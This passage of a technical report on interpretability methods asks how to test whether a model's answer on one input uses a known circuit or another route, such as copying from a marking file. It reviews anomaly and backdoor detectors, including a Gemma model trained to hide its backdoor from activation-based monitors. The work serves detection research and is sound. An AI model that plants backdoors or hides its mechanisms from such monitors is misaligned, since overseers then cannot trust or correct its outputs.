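Those honest inputs, such as German word problems without a marking file, are the first control. The tester uses some as matched references and tests the others, whose gaps form a new calibration set. If the gap on x* is larger than all 39 control gaps, p = 1/40 = 0.025. If ten control gaps are at least as large, p = 11/40 = 0.275. The hypothesis under test is now that x* is an honest German word problem like the others, which is much closer to what the tester wants to know. The test still depends on how closely the controls resemble x*. If one person wrote all 39 controls in the same style, x* may stand out because of its style.

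The tester can also compare the controls with the pass mark from the trusted inputs. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one control in twenty should fail. Four or more failures among twenty would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the tester should conclude that the shift itself causes failures.

Such failures are common even within one language. When Rai and colleagues varied the entity-binding prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. They counted a drop as a failure only if it exceeded the normal variation between random resamples of the test prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found an even sharper division in GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, where the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections.

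If many controls fail, a failure of x* is weak evidence unless its gap is much larger than theirs. A pass is what the tester would expect from an honest input if the controls also pass, but it is suspicious if they fail, because x* still passes under replacements that make honest inputs fail. This could happen if x* relies on heads inside the circuit that copy "82" from a marking file, for example, since those heads may not need the language signal that the adding heads need.

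### Inputs known to use another mechanism

The second control shows whether the check can detect the suspected mechanism. The tester can reuse the edited marking file that lists "99" for 37 + 45, and keep only the prompts on which the unmodified model answers "99". These positive controls should fail the check. If they pass, a pass on x* is no evidence against copying. If they fail and x* passes, the model probably didn't copy on x* in the way it did on the controls.

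Positive controls also help to interpret a failure. If they fail and x* fails in a similar way, for instance if restoring the same components closes the gap in both cases, copying becomes a more likely explanation. If the positive controls pass but x* fails, the cause is probably something other than that form of copying.

A wrong answer in the file makes copying easy to confirm, but it may also make the copying easier for the check to detect. When the file lists the right answer, the model may both add and copy. A discussion under Erik Jenner's post about research projects raises the same difficulty with a suffix that forces the model to answer "170" to any sum: if the sum really is 170, it is hard to know how much the suffix contributed. The tester should therefore confirm with an edited entry that the model copies on a prompt, then use the same prompt with the correct entry as one of the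 positive controls. These controls should come from the same model and task as x*, because Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

Two quicker tests can show whether a pass is evidence for the circuit. The first is to remove the circuit's components and check that this destroys performance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) confirms this, so its evidence is not only that the circuit still works when everything else is removed. The second is to keep only a random set of components of the same size as the circuit. If random sets preserve the answer on x* equally well, the pass is not evidence for that particular circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) turns this comparison into a formal test.

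*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model learns labels from examples in its prompt. On one type of label, the intact model's margin was 0.55. Keeping only 79 chosen heads and resampling the rest lowered the margin by 0.28. Keeping a random set of about the same size lowered it by 0.65, nearly as much as the 0.69 drop from keeping no heads.

### Decision table

The table combines the verdict on x* under the original references, the verdict on x* under matched references, and the result for benign controls with the same shift, which also use matched references. Each pass threshold comes from held-out trusted inputs whose references follow the same rule. The controls pass as a group if individual controls fail no more often than the chosen false-alarm rate allows.

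| Original references | Matched references | Benign controls | What the tester may conclude | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Another mechanism probably contributes to the output | Restore the replaced parts in groups to find it, then judge whether it is legitimate |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Incomplete circuit for this kind of input; no verdict on x* | Extend the circuit on other benign inputs of this kind and repeat the check |
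| Fail | Pass | Pass | The first failure was probably an artefact of the replacement | Confirm that positive controls fail with the matched references |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | No verdict; x* survives replacements that stop honest inputs | Search the matched references for the suspect feature |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Another mechanism probably contributes; errors may have cancelled under the original references | Replace the outside parts in separate groups |
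| Pass | Fail | Fail | Artefact of the matched references or incomplete circuit; no verdict on x* | Check how positions line up and what the references insert |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | No sign of another mechanism outside the circuit | Run positive controls, then edit x* to test the circuit itself |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | No verdict; the output may use a route that honest inputs don't | Edit the suspected source in x* and run the unmodified model |

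When the matched references are clean, these rules correctly classify the honest long answer's failure in the invented grading network as an artefact. For both answers that contain a shortcut, the rules suggest that another mechanism is at work.

When x* fails only with the original references, the tester should run the benign controls with those references. If the controls also fail, the shift explains the failure, and the circuit probably leaves out something that this kind of input needs, as it left out length in the grading network. If the controls pass, x* has some other feature that the matched references supply, and that could be the suspect feature.

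### What to report

A report of the check should state:

- the model, the circuit, and the inputs and replacement method that produced the circuit;
- what the check replaced, in what units, and how it lined up token positions;
- where the references came from, which features they share with x*, who vetted them, and how many distinct ones there were;
- the measure of the gap, its sign, the summary over draws and the spread;
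- the number of held-out inputs, the p-value, and the cut-off with the date when the tester fixed it;
- any weights, the features behind them, the effective sample size and the smallest p-value that x* could have received;
- the number of benign and positive controls, how the tester confirmed what mechanism they use, and how many failed;
- every setting the tester tried on x*, including those that gave a different verdict;
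- the conclusion, with "no verdict" recorded separately from a pass.

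## How ablation-based detectors have done on shifted inputs

No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure (a known circuit, resampled replacements and a pass mark from held-out inputs) on inputs unlike the trusted set. The closest evidence comes from detectors that use parts of this procedure. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained language models to answer questions by two different rules, then tried to tell from a model's internal workings which rule it was using.

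### Two rules and two groups of names

EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open language model, on yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. The training answer was correct if the prompt named Alice and followed a faulty rule if it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Alice and Bob agree that 12 + 14 = 50 is false, so the answer alone doesn't always show which rule the model used.

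In an early version of the task, a simple detector scored an average of 0.95 out of 1, but it could have done so using just the name. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 that play Alice's role and 16 that play Bob's. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice names, while the test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve other names from each group. Honest test questions therefore differed from the trusted ones in both difficulty and name. Johnston and colleagues, who wrote up the experiments, found that the extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every dataset except modular addition.

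### Estimated ablations as features

Some of the detectors looked at activations directly. Others used the effect of ablating each attention head, which EleutherAI estimated without running the ablation. Let S be the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", a the head's activation on x*, and m its mean activation. Then

estimated effect = (m − a) · ∂S/∂a,

where ∂S/∂a is the rate at which S changes as the activation changes. If a head outputs a single number, with a = 2, m = 0.5 and a rate of 0.4, the estimate is −0.6, so mean ablation should lower S by about 0.6. This method, called attribution patching, is cheap because one backward pass through the network gives the rates for every head. But it assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. If a later unit is just below its threshold, its rate is zero, and the estimate misses the jump that a real replacement might cause.

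For each layer, the detector collects the estimated effects of all the heads and measures how unusual they are compared with the effects on trusted questions. It can use the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which is high when x* is much farther from its nearest trusted neighbours than they are from theirs. The detector then combines the scores from different layers.

These are approximate mean ablations of single heads, not causal scrubbing of a known circuit, and good results with mean ablation might not carry over to causal scrubbing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that even one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. The replacement is each head's mean activation, but EleutherAI doesn't say which inputs it averaged over.

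### Results on two models

The results use AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the backup-head comparison. Here, AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random Bob-like test question a higher anomaly score than a random Alice-like one, so guessing would score 0.5. EleutherAI fitted all the detectors in the table without using test data.

| Features and score | Mistral 7B, published average | Mistral 7B, nine shared datasets | Llama 3.1 8B, ten datasets | Llama 3.1 8B, seven datasets |
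|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.871 | 0.871 | 0.741 | 0.857 |
| Mean-ablation effects, Mahalanobis distance | 0.805 | 0.790 | 0.639 | 0.703 |
| Mean-ablation effects, local outlier factor | 0.849 | 0.836 | 0.730 | 0.829 |

The published Mistral averages are not quite comparable, because the activation detector has no result for squaring, which was easy for the other detectors. Averaging over only the nine shared datasets slightly widens the activation detector's lead.

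Johnston and colleagues later reported the reverse order on Mistral, with 0.816 for activations and 0.827 for mean-ablation effects, both using Mahalanobis distance. The activation detector's lower score is probably due to their per-dataset tables giving its results for a single layer, whereas the earlier average combined layers. The two kinds of feature are therefore close on Mistral. EleutherAI's team concluded in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that no method based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that used only activations.

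The Llama averages include three datasets (science questions, natural language inference and the hemispheres of cities) on which Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so a detector can't be expected to tell the groups apart. Leaving those datasets out raises all three averages, as the last column shows, but mean-ablation effects still do worse than activations. Activations scored only 0.491 on city populations and 0.541 on sentiment, although Llama did learn both rules for those datasets. On the five arithmetic datasets, activations averaged 0.993 and mean-ablation effects 0.821 when scored the same way.

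EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the Llama results discouraging, because a model could develop an important unwanted behaviour that these detectors would miss. The team then lowered the work's priority.

### Where the ablation effects helped and where they misled

The averages combine datasets with very different results. The next table gives Mistral's AUROC with Mahalanobis distance on six of these datasets. The last column includes only questions that Alice and Bob answer differently.

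| Dataset | Activations | Mean-ablation effects | Mean-ablation effects, answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.971 |
| City hemispheres | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.728 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.975 |
| Science questions | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.348 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.240 |

Natural language inference, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another, is the clear exception where ablation did better. Activations were barely better than guessing at separating the two rules, but the heads' effects on the answer separated them well. So ablation can reveal a difference that distance between activations does not detect. Combining the two kinds of feature requires some care, because averaging their anomaly scores gave 0.909 on this dataset, while joining the features into one list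 before scoring gave 0.468.

On science questions and sentiment, the mean-ablation detector did worse than guessing when the answers differed, usually ranking the honest answer as more anomalous. The science result is plausibly due to the trusted set, where more than 99% of correct answers were "true", while more than 99% were "false" in the test set. When Alice and Bob disagreed on a hard question, Alice therefore nearly always answered "false", and Bob answered "true", the usual correct answer in the trusted set. A detector that partly measures which answer the heads support would rate Alice's answers as more anomalous.

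Label reversal can't be the whole explanation. It was just as extreme for city populations, where every trusted answer was "true" and no honest test answer was, yet the mean-ablation detector scored 0.971 there when the answers differed. Sentiment had no such reversal and gave the worst result. Still, the reversal shows that a trusted set can differ from honest new inputs in a feature nobody meant to change. A tester could find this difference by counting the answers.

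Even a perfect AUROC wouldn't show that a threshold set on the trusted questions works, because the AUROC compares two groups of hard questions. Suppose trusted questions score between 1 and 3, honest hard ones between 8 and 10, and Bob-like hard ones between 11 and 13. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 3 would flag every honest hard question. EleutherAI's plots of city-population activations show a similar shift. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated the two rules, and the direction of next-greatest variation separated easy honest questions from hard honest ones. A tester would need benign controls as hard as the test questions to set a useful threshold.

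EleutherAI also tried a closely matched reference. They replaced each Alice prompt's activations with those from the same prompt with Bob's name. On several datasets, the estimated effects suggested that a connection between the last two MLP layers was important for switching between the rules. The head-based detectors could not have found this connection because they ablated only attention heads. The matched-reference test requires known examples of the anomalous behaviour, so it can't serve as a detector, but a tester who has such examples could use it to check that the ablated parts include the suspected route.

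### Putting a new input's variable into familiar runs

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing whether a known mechanism still operates on x*. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, they predict whether a model's answer is correct when the prompt differs from those used to find the mechanism.

Their method, counterfactual simulation, starts from a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. They use distributed alignment search to find the directions that hold this variable, training it on prompts that the model answers correctly. To test x*, they do the following:

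1. Run the model on x* and save the part of its activations that holds the variable.
2. Draw an input from a verified set, on which the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Run the model on the verified input, with the saved variable from x* in place of its own.
4. Check whether the output is what the hypothesis predicts.
5. Repeat with other verified inputs and average the results.

In the running example, the variable could be the sum. If the model represents 82 in the usual way on x*, inserting that variable from x* into a run on "21 + 17 =" should change the answer from "38" to "82". For IOI, the variable is the position of the name that doesn't repeat. If the right answer in x* is the second of two Chinese names, inserting the position variable from x* into a prompt about William and Elizabeth should make the model answer "Elizabeth".

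Written as a formula, with V for the variable and B for everything else in the run, the method estimates

P(output | V) = average over B of P(output | V, B).

V comes from x* and B from the verified inputs. This is similar to the circuit check with resampled replacements, since both take one part of the computation from x* and the rest from references. But here the patched run is almost entirely an ordinary run on a familiar prompt, whereas in the circuit check the whole circuit has to compute from x* while receiving signals from another text.

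Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two changes to the prompt, chosen because they left the task the same but lowered the model's accuracy. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. AUROC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. The table compares counterfactual simulation with the best of four scores based on the model's confidence, and with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones.

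| Task | Change to the prompt | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Another currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Is a price within a range? | Typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.875 |
| IOI | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| IOI | New template | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.815 |
| Which country is a city in? | Another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
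| Which country is a city in? | Other example cities | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Other option labels | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.765 |
| Multiple-choice exam | Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusing to identify Harry Potter texts | Longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Refusing to identify Harry Potter texts | New template | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. On prompts like those used to find the mechanism, the probe was nearly as good, averaging 0.883 over the five tasks, compared with 0.904 for counterfactual simulation. After the changes, the probe's average fell to 0.714 and counterfactual simulation's to 0.862. Unlike counterfactual simulation, the probe also needed wrong answers to learn from.

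The city task gives some idea of how results depend on the size of the shift. Each prompt began with two example cities from one country and then asked about a city in another country. The model was 89% accurate when the examples came from Vietnam and 72% accurate when they came from Suriname. Across seven countries, the AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed between 0.916 and 0.947, while the AUROC of one of the confidence scores fell from 0.903 with Vietnam to 0.693 with Suriname.

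The method is limited by its hypothesis, which for the exam questions, ranging from law to algebra, covers only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the answer. Even on unchanged prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 on these questions, while a confidence score reached 0.810. Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers that controlled the output well when swapped but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not its final answer is right. A part that passes a swap test may therefore provide little information about x*.

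These results are encouraging for references that differ from x*, because the verified prompts never matched the changed ones. A prompt with Chinese names supplied the variable, and one with common American names supplied everything else. But the method predicts only whether an answer is correct, so it can't detect whether the model copied that answer from a marking file.

### A detector without replacement activations

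Keenan and colleagues' functional attribution method perturbs the network's parameters and compares how losses change, so it does not require choosing which activations to insert. They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an attacker's chosen output.

On BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with planted backdoors, they used the score

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2,

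where a negative reduction or loss counts as zero. If a detector reduces attack success by 0.90 and clean accuracy by 0.04, its DER is 0.93. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.928. The next-best method averaged 0.833. For every detector that works on individual inputs, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest DER, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. A tester who had to set the threshold in advance would probably get a somewhat lower score.

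Functional attribution also worked when activations looked normal. Keenan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to hide its backdoor by making activations on triggered and clean texts hard to tell apart. Mahalanobis distance on activations had an AUROC of 0.660, compared with 1.000 for functional attribution.

The method still depends on a trusted set. On one image classifier, a version that groups trusted images by class scored 0.988 with only 50 trusted images for comparison, and gains were small beyond 250. The method also needs more clean data to guide the changes to the parameters. The experiments with language models used 313 trusted texts for comparison and another 4,096 to guide these changes.

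Contaminated reference data hurt detection mainly when it contained the mechanism being tested. When 5% of the trusted images had the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the simplest version of the detector and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that groups images by class. When the contaminated images had a different trigger, the scores hardly changed. This fits the invented grading network, where references containing the shortcut let other answers with the shortcut pass.

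Functional attribution also raises false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. Keenan and colleagues used it, with a slightly different measure of loss, to detect images unlike a classifier's training data. It scored 0.865 on datasets that looked similar to the training data and 0.904 on very different ones.

Functional attribution perfectly separated the two kinds of input for a model with Alice and Bob rules for addition when it could compare all the test inputs with one another. But the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and EleutherAI's activation detector had already scored 1.000 on addition with harder questions and new names, so this result doesn't show that functional attribution handles the shift better. Functional attribution was also much slower, taking about 26 seconds per input for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

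### The comparison that is missing

Causal scrubbing still seems to be a method for testing circuits rather than individual inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as one of two popular ways to validate a circuit. The survey also estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and notes that parts outside the circuit may handle edge cases. If they do, an honest model is most likely to need those parts on unusual inputs, and the check replaces them.

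None of the studies kept the detector and the test inputs fixed while changing where the replacement activations came from. EleutherAI tested replacing either a head's whole activation or only its ten main directions of variation. This changes how much the ablation removes, but not which inputs supply the replacement values. Huang and colleagues changed the test prompts in ten ways but always took the rest of the run from the same kind of verified prompt. Keenan and colleagues varied the size and purity of the trusted set, but their method inserts no activations.

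The models with two rules would suit the missing experiment, because researchers know which rule each prompt is meant to trigger. They could find a circuit on easy Alice-like questions, then run the check on hard questions of both kinds, using easy Alice-like questions, hard Alice-like questions, or a mixture that includes Bob-like questions as references. With the pass mark fixed in advance, they could measure how much matching on difficulty reduces spurious failures among Alice-like questions, and how many more Bob-like questions pass when the references include Bob-like ones.
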